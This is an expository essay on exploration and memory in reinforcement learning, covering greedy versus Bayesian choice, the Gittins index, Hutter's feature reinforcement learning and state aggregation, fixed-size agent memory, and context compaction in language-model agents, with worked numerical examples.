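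"Optimal" in this field means best on average over the prior, so an optimal agent can still do worse than another in a particular world. In the example, the planning agent ends up 0.6 behind the greedy one if the unknown action gives a reward of 0. For this reason, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the optimality of the Bayesian design among the myths of its field, and shows that other designs achieve more successes in some scenarios.

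### The Gittins index

A much simpler rule replaces the tree in multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. The agent pulls one of several arms in each cycle, and the other arms stay unchanged. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the agent can score each arm using only that arm's history, then pull the arm with the highest score. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) gives an infinite horizon and geometric discounting as the conditions for this rule to be optimal.

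The Gittins index of an arm is the highest discounted average reward the agent can get by playing the arm and choosing when to stop. It is also the amount that would have to be subtracted from each cycle's reward to make the agent indifferent between playing on and stopping.

The best plan for the unknown action is to try it for one cycle, then continue forever if the reward is 1 and stop if it is 0. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted reward is ½ × 1/(1 − γ). The expected discounted playing time is ½ × 1/(1 − γ) + ½, where the final ½ comes from the case in which the agent stops after one cycle. Dividing the reward by the playing time gives an index of 1/(2 − γ).

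If γ is 0, the index is 0.5, the value a greedy agent uses. It rises to 0.67 for γ = 0.5 and to 0.91 for γ = 0.9. The safe action always has an index of 0.6, so the agent tries the unknown action whenever γ is above 1/3. The amount above 0.5 is the value of information, which is higher for more patient agents.

The Gittins rule accounts for the long run in the number it gives each action. It looks greedy only because the agent then takes the action with the highest number. Kim and Lee's agent, which acts on predicted returns, chooses in a similar way.

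*The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, introduces its subject with a problem called Pandora's box, in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize it finds. Suppose box A costs 0.1 to open and certainly contains 0.5, while box B costs 0.15 and contains either 1 or nothing, with equal chance. A greedy agent opens A first, because its expected gain of 0.4 beats the 0.35 from B. B is still worth opening after that, so the agent opens both and earns 0.5 on average. An agent that opens B first opens A only if B is empty, and earns 0.55 on average. The greedy agent overlooks that the result from B can save it the cost of opening A.

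### Learners that stop too early

Discounting can keep even an optimal agent from learning. If the safe action gives a reward of 0.95 and γ is 0.9, the unknown action's index of 0.91 is too low for the agent ever to try it, even though in half of all cases it would give a reward of 1 in every cycle.

The economist Michael Rothschild found this effect in 1974 for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, the seller chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy for discounted profits, yet may never learn what the demand is. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller may choose any price in a range. Both sellers plan optimally, so these results don't count against greedy choice in particular.

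*Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) describes incomplete learning as unsettling for a seller who faces only one market and cannot average over all the markets that might have existed. The cause is impatience. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* notes that learning under the Gittins rule is incomplete only when future rewards are discounted, and that Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version learns completely. Similarly, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter report in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI does not in general explore enough to be asymptotically optimal.

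Greedy learners have a worse problem, because they stop learning even when it would sacrifice little reward and they have plenty of time. Harrison and colleagues study a seller who always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. In one example, the seller doesn't know whether a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which is correct from a sale or a refusal at that price.

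If the seller assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second formula, the average chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5p, and the expected revenue p(1 − 0.5p) is highest at p = 1. The seller charges 1, learns nothing about which formula is true, and so charges every later customer 1 as well. This loses about 8 per cent of the achievable revenue if the first formula is true and about 6 per cent if the second is.

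Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that such failures are common. Suppose a greedy agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses between two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. If it initially expects 0.6 from the first arm and 0.5 from the second, it has at least a 0.1 probability of never trying the second, which is the difference between the two expected rewards.

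To prove this, let Z be the expected advantage of the first arm, given the history. Z starts at 0.1, and while new evidence moves it up or down, its average stays at 0.1. The agent tries the second arm only once Z has fallen to zero or below, so the cases in which it does so add nothing positive to the average. In the remaining cases Z is at most 1, so their total probability must be at least 0.1 to keep the average at 0.1.

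Never trying the second arm is harmless if that arm is worse. But if the prior leaves a real chance that the second arm is much better, however much reward the first arm gives, the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

Looking a few cycles ahead doesn't solve the problem. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) consider a series of agents, such as people who try several prompts on an AI system and share the results. Each agent makes a fixed number of choices, sees the complete record of its predecessors, and plans optimally for its own turn. Each choice of an arm carries a small penalty. However many choices each agent gets, there is some probability that the group gives up on the better arm for good, and the expected loss again grows in proportion to time. In the example with the safe action, planning two cycles ahead was enough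 only because a single trial settled the question.

All this is a strong case against greedy choice, but a weaker one for searching the whole tree. Harrison and colleagues also tested two modified versions of the greedy pricing rule. With either version, a seller's total loss compared with one who knows the demand from the start stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Both did so well in simulations that Harrison and colleagues see no practical point in searching for an exactly optimal policy. Their paper covers only two possible demand curves, and a good simple rule is much harder to find for an agent that knows almost nothing about its environment. But where people understand the problem, a small correction to the greedy rule may bring most of the benefit of searching the whole tree.

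### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy choice is optimal when the agent's action affects neither what happens later in the world nor what the agent learns. The rest of the tree then has the same expected value whatever the agent does now, so the agent's choice can change only the expected next reward.

Sequence prediction is the standard case. In Hutter's version, the agent guesses the next bit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The guess doesn't affect the sequence, and the agent learns the true bit either way, because a reward of 0 after guessing "1" means the bit was 0. An agent that knows the probabilities therefore does best by always guessing the more likely bit, whatever its horizon.

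Hutter also describes an agent that looks for the lowest value of an unknown function. Unlike the predictor, this agent finds out only about the input it tries. The function's value at each of its two inputs, 0 and 1, is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance. A greedy agent tries input 0 and gets, say, a 2. The expected value at input 1 is 2.5, so it stays with input 0 forever. Trying input 1 would add 0.5 on average in that cycle, but has a one in four chance of finding a 1, which the agent could then get in every later cycle. If more than three cycles remain, trying input 1 therefore lowers the expected total.

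The simplification is less exact for AIXI, even in a pure prediction task, because the universal mixture includes programs in which the agent's guesses influence later bits, and AIXI can't rule them out in advance. Hutter analyses a version with a horizon of one. For a sequence that a program of K bits can generate, he bounds the agent's errors by roughly 2^K, while the bound for a pure predictor grows in proportion to K. With K = 20, the bound is about a million errors for the agent and a few dozen at most for the pure predictor. He suspects that the agent's actual number of errors is also proportional to K, since he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse.

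Greedy choice can also succeed under a weaker condition, which is that knowing the expected reward of any inferior arm is enough to tell that it is inferior. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for problems with finitely many possible reward functions. A learner succeeds in this sense if its average loss per cycle, compared with always choosing the best arm, shrinks to zero whatever data it starts with.

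Two arms whose expected rewards are known to add up to 1 satisfy this condition, because an agent that keeps getting 0.4 on average from one can infer that the other yields 0.6 on average. The safe and unknown actions do not satisfy it. If the unknown action yields 1, the safe one is inferior, but its steady reward of 0.6 is equally consistent with a world in which it is the best choice. Slivkins and colleagues call such an alternative world a decoy, and prove that if one exists, a greedy learner can get permanently stuck on it.

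Most of the standard bandit problems that Slivkins and colleagues examine have decoys in almost every instance. Always choosing what seems best works better when circumstances vary from one cycle to the next. A doctor who does this will give different drugs to different patients, and so learn about several drugs without experimenting. This works if the patients are diverse enough and each drug's effect depends on their characteristics in a simple way, such as linearly. But Slivkins and colleagues point out that under their condition the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed.

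## The case for compressing histories into states

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs this morning's forecast but not last month's. If most decisions are like this, an agent should use a map φ to turn each history h into a state s = φ(h), and choose its action based on s alone. When there are few states, they also recur often enough for the agent to learn from experience. In the corridor task, the state can be a single bit that records which way the light pointed.

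### Maps that lose nothing

An agent that knows the rules of its POMDP can replace its history with a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given that history. *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses a standard test problem called Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The tiger and the gold are then randomly placed again.

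After one report of "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. A second "left" raises this to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, while a "right" brings it back to 0.5. The belief depends only on one side's lead in reports over the other, so the histories "left" and "left, right, left" give the same belief and the agent can treat them as one state. Opening the opposite door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 with a lead of one, and about 6.7 with a lead of two.

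Compressing histories into belief states loses no value because the current belief and the next action determine the probabilities of the next percept and the next belief. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) notes that the belief is one possible choice of φ because it is a function of the complete history. However, the agent has to know the rules of the POMDP, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. Hutter suggests rounding them, which makes the compression approximate.

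Predictive state representations avoid hidden states. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) defines a test as a sequence of possible future observations. The state is a list of probabilities for a few core tests, chosen so that the probability of every other test can be calculated from them by a linear formula. In Tiger, the test "the next report is left" has probability 0.15 + 0.7b, where b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, so this test's probability carries the same information as the belief. Finding core tests from experience is difficult, though Daswani and colleagues report much progress.

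Bisimulation is a condition for merging histories into states. Two histories are bisimilar if every action has the same probabilities of next reward and next state after either one, where each state is a group of bisimilar histories. If φ maps histories to states, the condition is P(s′, r | h, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) for every history h that φ maps to s. The compressed process is then an ordinary MDP.

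Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that solving this small MDP also solves the original problem. Let δ be the largest difference between an action's true optimal value after a history and its value in the small MDP. Each value is the expected next reward plus γ times the value of what follows. The rewards and probabilities match, so the two values can differ only in the second term, by at most γδ. This means δ ≤ γδ, and since γ is below 1, δ must be zero.

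Much current work trains neural networks to compress observations in this way. The compressed state is usually required to predict the reward and the next compressed state. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) express these two requirements as a single condition on φ. They then prove that properties such as value functions and safety conditions carry over between the original system and the compressed one. Previously, researchers had often analysed each variant from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also note that practical methods tend to combine several training objectives, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. They trace this problem partly to work by Luo and others in 2025.

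They call preserving the dynamics a strong requirement, and the corridor shows why. The remembered bit doesn't meet it, because the reward arrives only in cycle 5 and the bit doesn't record the cycle, yet the agent loses nothing by acting on the bit.

### Learning the map

All three kinds of exact compression help most when someone already understands the environment. Hutter's feature reinforcement learning is meant for an agent that doesn't yet understand its environment. No single measure of similarity suits all environments, so the agent uses its own experience to determine which histories count as similar.

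The method starts with a candidate map, such as "the last two observations", and uses it to turn the recorded history into a sequence of states. It then gives the map a cost:

Cost(φ) = code length of the states, given the actions + code length of the rewards, given the states and actions + code length of φ itself

A code length is the number of bits needed to write a sequence down, so predictable sequences have short codes. A thousand tosses of a fair coin take a thousand bits, while a thousand identical symbols take almost none. The code must also include the MDP's estimated probabilities, which take about ½ log₂ n bits each for a sequence of length n.

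There is a trade-off between the first two terms. If φ maps every history to the same state, the states add nothing to the cost, but any pattern in the rewards that depends on the past is lost. If φ keeps the whole history, no state recurs, so there are no repeated transitions to count. The observations do not appear in the cost, so the agent does not need to predict every pixel its camera records.

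Hutter illustrates this with an environment in which each observation is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last k observations. His formulas, which leave out the small cost of φ itself, give these costs in bits for 1,000 cycles:

| Observations kept | States | Code for states | Code for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
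| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Keeping two observations gives the lowest cost, because two are enough to determine the reward and a third only adds probabilities to estimate. After only 16 cycles, however, there is so little data that keeping no observations has a lower cost (38 bits) than keeping two (40 bits).

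Hutter's simplest version then searches over context trees, which let the number of remembered observations vary with what those observations were. The search picks a state at random and either splits it by looking one observation further back or merges it with its neighbours. It accepts any change that reduces the total code length, and accepts one that increases it by c bits with probability 2^(−c).

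The table shows how such a search can get stuck. After 1,000 cycles, the first remembered observation raises the cost by 21 bits, so the search would accept it only about once in two million attempts, even though the second would then save 940 bits. After 16 cycles, the increase is only 6 bits, and the chance of accepting it is one in 64. Nguyen and colleagues later ran ten searches in parallel, some more likely than others to accept worse maps, and exchanged results between them.

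Once the search has produced a map, the remaining steps are standard. The agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by counting, solves Bellman's equation for the resulting MDP, and takes the best action. To make it explore, Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward. In the agent's model, every action has some chance of leading there, and this chance shrinks each time the agent tries the action.

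### Merging histories with different futures

Hutter's 2009 criterion for mapping histories to states favours maps that produce something close to an MDP. Hutter showed in 2014 that this is stricter than necessary, since histories can share a state if their optimal action-values agree, even when different things happen after them.

A version of his example with γ = ½ has a poor group of situations worth 2/3 and a good group worth 4/3. (Values here are discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ.) The poor group consists of two situations, A and B. A gives a reward of 1/6 and then leads to either group with equal chance, so it is worth 1/6 + ½ × 1 = 2/3. B gives no reward but always leads to the good group, so it is worth 0 + ½ × 4/3 = 2/3. A and B have the same value, but they are not bisimilar, because A leads to the good group only half the time and B always does.

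Hutter builds an MDP from such a group of histories by averaging their rewards and transition probabilities, with any weights. Both histories have value 2/3, so the averaged state does too. The resulting MDP gives the optimal values and actions, even though it describes the behaviour of the compressed process wrongly.

Agreement on only the best action would not be enough, as another of Hutter's examples shows. Action α always leads to situation 0, and gives a reward of 1/6 if taken in situation 0 and 1 if taken in situation 1. Action β leads to either situation with equal chance, and gives 0 in situation 0 and 1/2 in situation 1. A greedy agent should take α in both situations because its immediate reward is higher. But an agent that always takes α is nearly always in situation 0 and averages 1/6, while one that always takes β averages 1/4. If the two situations are merged, β is therefore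 the best action in the resulting MDP, even though it is the wrong action in both original situations. The same reversal occurs for any discount factor below 2/5, and Hutter says that other examples cover the remaining discount factors.

His main theorem applies this idea to every environment at once. Let φ map each history to the list of its optimal action-values, one per action, rounded to a grid. Histories with the same rounded list share a state. If the agent accepts a loss of at most ε compared with the optimal value, the number of states it needs is at most

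(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, geometric discounting, and finitely many actions, observations and rewards. It does not require the environment to be Markov, stationary or ergodic, and the number of possible observations doesn't enter the bound.

The bound is finite but large. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. If the agent has two actions and accepts a loss of 1, the bound is 3,000², or nine million states. With four actions, it rises to 81 trillion. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, it is 90 billion. Many environments will need far fewer states, but the theorem does not identify them.

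Grouping histories by their optimal value and best action would need a number of states merely proportional to the number of actions. Hutter proved that this works when the values within each group agree exactly, but left open whether it works when they agree only approximately, which is the case that matters in practice.

Majeed and Hutter's *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the results to maps that merge history-action pairs. In Tiger, opening the right door after two reports of "left" is the mirror image of opening the left door after two reports of "right". A map on histories alone has to keep these two histories separate because they call for different actions, but a map on pairs can merge the two pairs. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Majeed and Hutter with finding several classes of such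 maps that preserve value without the Markov property. Majeed's *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the guarantees extend beyond finite-state POMDPs, but cautions that having fewer states and actions is necessary, not sufficient, for faster learning.

### Experiments with learned maps

Nguyen and colleagues ran the first empirical test of feature reinforcement learning. Their agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for a good context tree, and then used Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates of action-values after each step. One task was a 4 × 4 grid in which the observations carry no information, so the agent has to remember its own moves. The agent found an optimal policy with a tree of 34 states. Active-LZ, a competing method based on data compression, had not found one after 50,000 cycles. In Cheese Maze, where a mouse sees only the walls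 around it and several of the eleven cells look alike, the agent's tree had 43 states.

In Tiger the agent found a tree with 39 states, and its average reward matched that of MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that averages over many context trees instead of picking one. Both agents learned to listen twice, open a door if the reports agreed, and otherwise listen once more and go with the majority. The belief state shows that this policy isn't optimal, although Nguyen and colleagues say it is. After "left, right, left", left leads by only one report, and opening a door then loses 6.5 on average. The policy earns about 0.33 per cycle, whereas waiting until one side leads by two earns about 1.08. Short stretches of recent history are a poor way to store a count, and here that may have lost the agent more than two thirds of the available reward.

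*Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) scores a map by how badly it predicts the agent's return, plus a penalty for size, instead of by code lengths. This avoids adding states for details that are predictable but irrelevant to the agent's choices. The resulting trees were smaller, with 16 states in Cheese Maze and seven in Tiger. With the Tiger tree, the agent can follow the rule of waiting until the last two reports agree, which earns about 0.67 per cycle.

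They also tried a larger problem, Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent receives only 16 bits about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Over 350,000 cycles, the new method earned about as much reward as MC-AIXI-CTW.

| | History-based Q-learning | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.4 GB | 14.5 GB |
| Time | 17.5 hours | 49.5 hours |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |

The savings are large, but the comparison comes from a single run. Daswani and colleagues also had to shorten MC-AIXI-CTW's memory to two percepts and its lookahead to two cycles, because the fuller version ran out of computer memory. They suspect a short memory may even help in this game.

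A context tree of limited depth fails in a long enough corridor, just as a fixed window does. In their 2014 review, Daswani and colleagues report that trees with loops solved T-Maze, a corridor task that ordinary context trees had failed to solve.

### Logical features for AIXI

An agent can also combine compression with AIXI's averaging over models. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) describe histories by predicates, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the infection rate in some group exceeds a given level. The answers to a set of predicates form the state. Their agent averages over many models built from these predicates, giving simpler models more weight, and plans by sampling possible futures. Five predicates already give 2^32, or about four billion, such models, but the models' tree structure lets the agent compute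 the average without listing them.

The agent was tested on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. It could vaccinate or quarantine groups of people, or do nothing. From 1,489 candidate predicates, a selection procedure kept those that helped to predict rewards, including rare ones. The agent learned to end epidemics, relying mainly on quarantine when vaccines were weak and on vaccination when they were strong. It did not improve when the predicates were chosen by random forests, a standard method.

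Two older methods that build their states one predicate at a time didn't improve either. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that the task needs many predicates together. The coin-toss example had the same difficulty, because the first observation seemed useless without the second.

The agent also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. The selected predicates mostly described the current infection rate, so the agent was in the same state whether or not it had just vaccinated everyone. The compressed state omitted this fact, which was in the history, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues note that even the full set of predicates could not isolate it.

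In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), a human can add predicates while the agent is running. Every 4,000 cycles, the agent drops its lowest-weighted model and receives a new one, with weights based on how well each model has predicted rewards. Over five runs with different random seeds, the agent clearly outperformed the same two older methods on the epidemic and taxi tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, one of the older methods was more stable.

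The researchers used a simulated expert instead of a human in these experiments. They made its suggestions improve by raising the share of informative predicates in new models from 5 per cent in steps of 5 points. They acknowledge that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert".

### Can the agent find the map?

A small map may exist even if the agent has no way to find it. Hutter raises this objection to his own theorem. The map in the theorem groups histories by their optimal action-values, and an agent that knew those values could simply take the action with the highest value.

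He replies that the agent doesn't have to construct this map and can instead start with a large collection of candidates and a learning method that favours those that represent the action-values well. The theorem then lets the agent ignore whether a candidate produces an MDP. This makes the search easier in one respect, since more maps are acceptable, but the collection is no smaller.

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the number of candidate context trees. With two actions and two observations, there are 5 trees that look back one cycle, 677 that look back two, about 210 billion that look back three, and about 2 × 10^45 that look back four. No agent can examine them all, and a random search is not guaranteed to find a good one.

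A bad map is also hard to recognize. Even if φ sends every history to a single state, the resulting MDP has an exact solution, and nothing in that solution indicates that information is missing. Hutter proposes comparing each map with finer ones. If splitting a state changes the estimated values or the best action, the coarser map loses relevant information. An exhaustive search using these comparisons finds the smallest exact map, given unlimited data and a collection that contains at least one exact map. In 2014 Hutter listed an algorithm with guarantees for limited data as future work. Related algorithms by Maillard, Munos and Ryabko had guarantees, but only if at least one candidate map produced a true MDP.

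The data can also be inadequate. If a door opens only after 20 correct presses on two buttons, random pressing gets the sequence right about once in a million attempts. Until that happens, a map that ignores the buttons looks best.

The objection is right that no general guarantee exists. The experiments do not refute it, because they succeeded where people had chosen a suitable family of maps, such as short context trees for short-term memory or infection rates for epidemics. This falls short of Hutter's original aim of automating the designer's work. But the objection is a weak argument for AIXI, which avoids the search for a map only by averaging over all programs, and no computer can do that.

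Feature reinforcement learning also requires a record of the past. The agent chooses its actions from a compressed state, but it needs the original history to evaluate a new map, which may depend on details that the current map ignores. In Pocman, Daswani and colleagues limited memory use by deleting everything older than about 100,000 cycles, so the agent could not use earlier experience to evaluate later maps.

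## The case for a memory of fixed size

Unlike an agent that uses feature reinforcement learning, an agent with a fixed-size memory keeps no record of its old experience. Each percept changes the memory, and the agent can't recover anything the memory doesn't hold.

The case for a memory of fixed size starts with the "big world hypothesis", the subject of a talk summarized in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) notice *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023). According to this hypothesis, the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) base a research programme on this view in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. Their agent has a perception component that updates a summary of the past in every cycle, and all its other parts work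 from that summary. They argue that computing power keeps growing but is never infinite, and that acting fast is sometimes better than acting well.

A small agent in a big world may also have to keep learning even when nothing in the world changes. A courier who can memorize the streets of only one district has to start learning again after every transfer, even if the streets themselves never change. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns this idea into two requirements for test environments: extra capacity should always help, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

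Some researchers create such a setting by putting an arbitrary cap on the agent's memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit by making the agent a program that runs inside its environment, like a finite pattern of cells on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life. However large the agent gets, it is still smaller than its environment.

### How the memory changes

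Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give the update rule in a general form. If xₜ is the agent state at the start of cycle t, then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, eₜ, uₜ)

where uₜ is a random number that the agent may use. The agent state has three parts. One describes the agent's present situation, such as which way the light pointed. Another holds what the agent has learned about its environment, such as estimated action-values. The last is for bookkeeping, such as a clock.

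In the corridor task, the memory can be a single bit, which the rule sets when the light comes on and leaves unchanged while the agent sees only corridor. Unlike a fixed window, this works for a corridor of any length. In Tiger, a memory with five values can store which side has more reports and by how many, up to a lead of two. That is enough to follow the policy of waiting until one side leads by two, which the agent with the 39-state context tree did not find.

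The weakness of a fixed-size memory is that the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. If an agent with its complete history discovers after a thousand corridors that the light was important, it can look back at all thousand lights, but an agent that used its one bit to record something else has to start collecting evidence at that point.

### The best policy for a given memory

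An agent can fall short of the best policy on histories for two reasons, and the total loss is their sum:

(best policy on histories − best policy on this memory) + (best policy on this memory − what the agent achieves)

Here each policy stands for its long-run average reward. The first difference depends only on the memory's design. An agent that forgets the light can earn at most 0.5 in the corridor, so it has nothing left to learn once it earns 0.5. Supporters of a fixed memory therefore judge learning by the second difference.

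Dong and colleagues prove a bound on both. Their agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of memory state and action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. After each cycle, it moves the estimate for the combination it just used towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next memory state. It adds a large bonus for combinations it has rarely tried, so it explores. It also slowly lengthens its effective horizon, which reaches about 10 cycles after 100,000 cycles of interaction.

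After T cycles, the agent's average loss per cycle compared with the best policy on histories is at most roughly

(√(S × A) + τ) / T^(1/5) + 4Δ

plus terms that shrink faster. This leaves out constants and logarithms in the first term. S is the number of memory states that describe the agent's situation, and A is the number of actions. The other two quantities need more explanation.

Δ is the distortion, the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that lead to the same memory state. The bound uses the worst case over all effective horizons of at least τ. The first part of the bound shrinks to zero over time, but 4Δ remains. Dong and colleagues show that in some environments every policy that relies on the memory loses at least Δ, so their agent's long-run loss there is within a factor of four of the smallest such a policy can achieve.

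The averaging time τ measures how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that uses only this memory. From any history, that policy's expected average reward over T cycles must lie within τ/T of its long-run average. The bound does not depend on the size of the environment or on the possibly infinite time needed to evaluate the best policy that uses complete histories.

The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1 that the agent can compute from its memory, and an update rule that the designer fixes in advance. It doesn't assume an MDP, separate episodes or a known lifetime. The averaging time τ must also be finite. If a robot can drive off a cliff and earn nothing afterwards, its average reward from the bottom of the cliff never approaches its average from the top, so no finite τ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. The agent can therefore operate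 in any environment, but the guarantee requires something close to the assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes.

The bound is also very loose. Because of the exponent 1/5, reducing the first term to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many cycles. For two memory states and two actions, the bound's constants keep that term above 1, the largest possible loss, for about 4 × 10^16 cycles, or over a billion years at one cycle per second. Dong and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be very weak and are useful mainly for qualitative insight.

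### A service station with one bit of memory

They illustrate the method with a service station that has room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one cycle and costs $0.50, while slow service is free but has a 1/2 chance of finishing in each cycle. If the last twelve customers were all served in one cycle, a new one arrives as soon as the station is free; otherwise, the chance of an arrival drops to about 10 per cent per cycle.

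Always choosing fast service earns the maximum of $0.50 per cycle. Always choosing slow service earns about $0.09, because a customer then arrives only every 11 cycles on average. A manager who only occasionally tries fast service sees almost no benefit, since one slow job in twelve is enough to keep customers away. Dong and colleagues tested two simple methods that start with slow service, and neither ever switched to fast service. Their own agent remembered only whether a customer was present, yet its earnings improved as it learned that fast service brings more customers.

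The distortion in this example is large. After one slow job, each of the next twelve customers takes about ten cycles to arrive instead of one, which costs a patient station around $50. Two histories that agree on whether a customer is present can differ in value by this amount. The theorem's bound on the loss is therefore about $200 per cycle, even though a one-bit memory can represent the best policy and lose nothing. The bound is this loose because distortion includes every difference in value, even when the best action is the same.

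### Learning what to remember

Sutton and colleagues call perception perhaps the least understood part of their agent and leave open how it should learn its update rule. One approach trains the memory to predict future observations, but this can waste capacity on details that don't affect the agent's choices.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the memory directly for reward. Their update rule is random. It gives a probability ν for each new memory state, given the old state, the last action and the new observation, and the policy π gives a probability for each action in the new memory state. After an episode, the method changes the parameters of both in the direction

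sum over cycles of (reward from this cycle to the end) × gradient of [log ν(new memory) + log π(action)]

Learning makes the agent more likely to repeat memory changes and actions that were followed by high rewards. On average, this moves the agent's parameters in exactly the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities, because they don't depend on those parameters and so drop out of the gradient.

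Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the gradient falls towards zero as one over the square root of the number of episodes. The agent approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, which need not be the best policy for a memory of that size. The corridor has such a point. Let m be how much more likely the bit is to be 1 after a left light than after a right one, and p how much more likely the agent is to turn left when the bit is 1 than when it is 0. The expected reward is ½ + ½mp. If m and p are both zero, changing either one alone gains nothing, so the gradient is zero and the agent earns 0.5. Random noise in training will usually push the agent away from this point, but the theorem does not rule out ending there.

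In experiments, the method beat two predictive methods on all five tasks: two mazes, treating patients, repairing a machine, and balancing a pole when only velocities are visible. Each method trained for a million cycles, with ten random seeds. The predictive methods had as many real numbers as the new method had memory states, so they could store more. Results in the mazes fluctuated a lot, a known problem with this kind of gradient estimate. Kar and colleagues define success by the best policy on histories, but these experiments compare only limited memories with one another.

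Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, separate the two tasks. An inner loop learns a policy for a given update rule from recorded data, and an outer loop tests that policy in the environment and adjusts the rule. They prove that the inner loop converges even when the environment depends on the whole past, as long as the data cover every combination of memory state and action and have stable statistics. It converges to the best policy for an averaged model of the memory, but that policy may not be good for the real environment. They call this gap "representational" and note that it has no general bound without assuming more structure. If the environment is a POMDP, the outer loop approaches a point where small changes to the rule don't help, and one version of it approaches the best possible mixture of a given set of rules.

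### Full transcripts in language-model agents

Anyone who builds agents from language models now has to choose between keeping the full history and keeping a limited memory. Such an agent calls tools, for instance to search the web or run code, and adds each call and its result to a transcript. The model usually reads the whole transcript before every step, so its policy depends on the full history, though it doesn't search a tree of possible futures. The transcript can outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Long transcripts are also expensive, because providers charge by the token (a word or part of one).

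Many systems therefore use context compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the transcript. The summary and the steps after it form an agent state, which the next compaction summarizes. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards is unavailable to the model in later steps, and that earlier work gives no formal guarantees about what a compaction keeps.

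*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of record on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The first was the full transcript. The second replaced every tool result more than ten steps old with a short placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. This saves many tokens, because tool results make up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average step. The third used a model to summarize older steps, 21 at a time, and left the last ten unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

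| Model | Full transcript | Old results dropped | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

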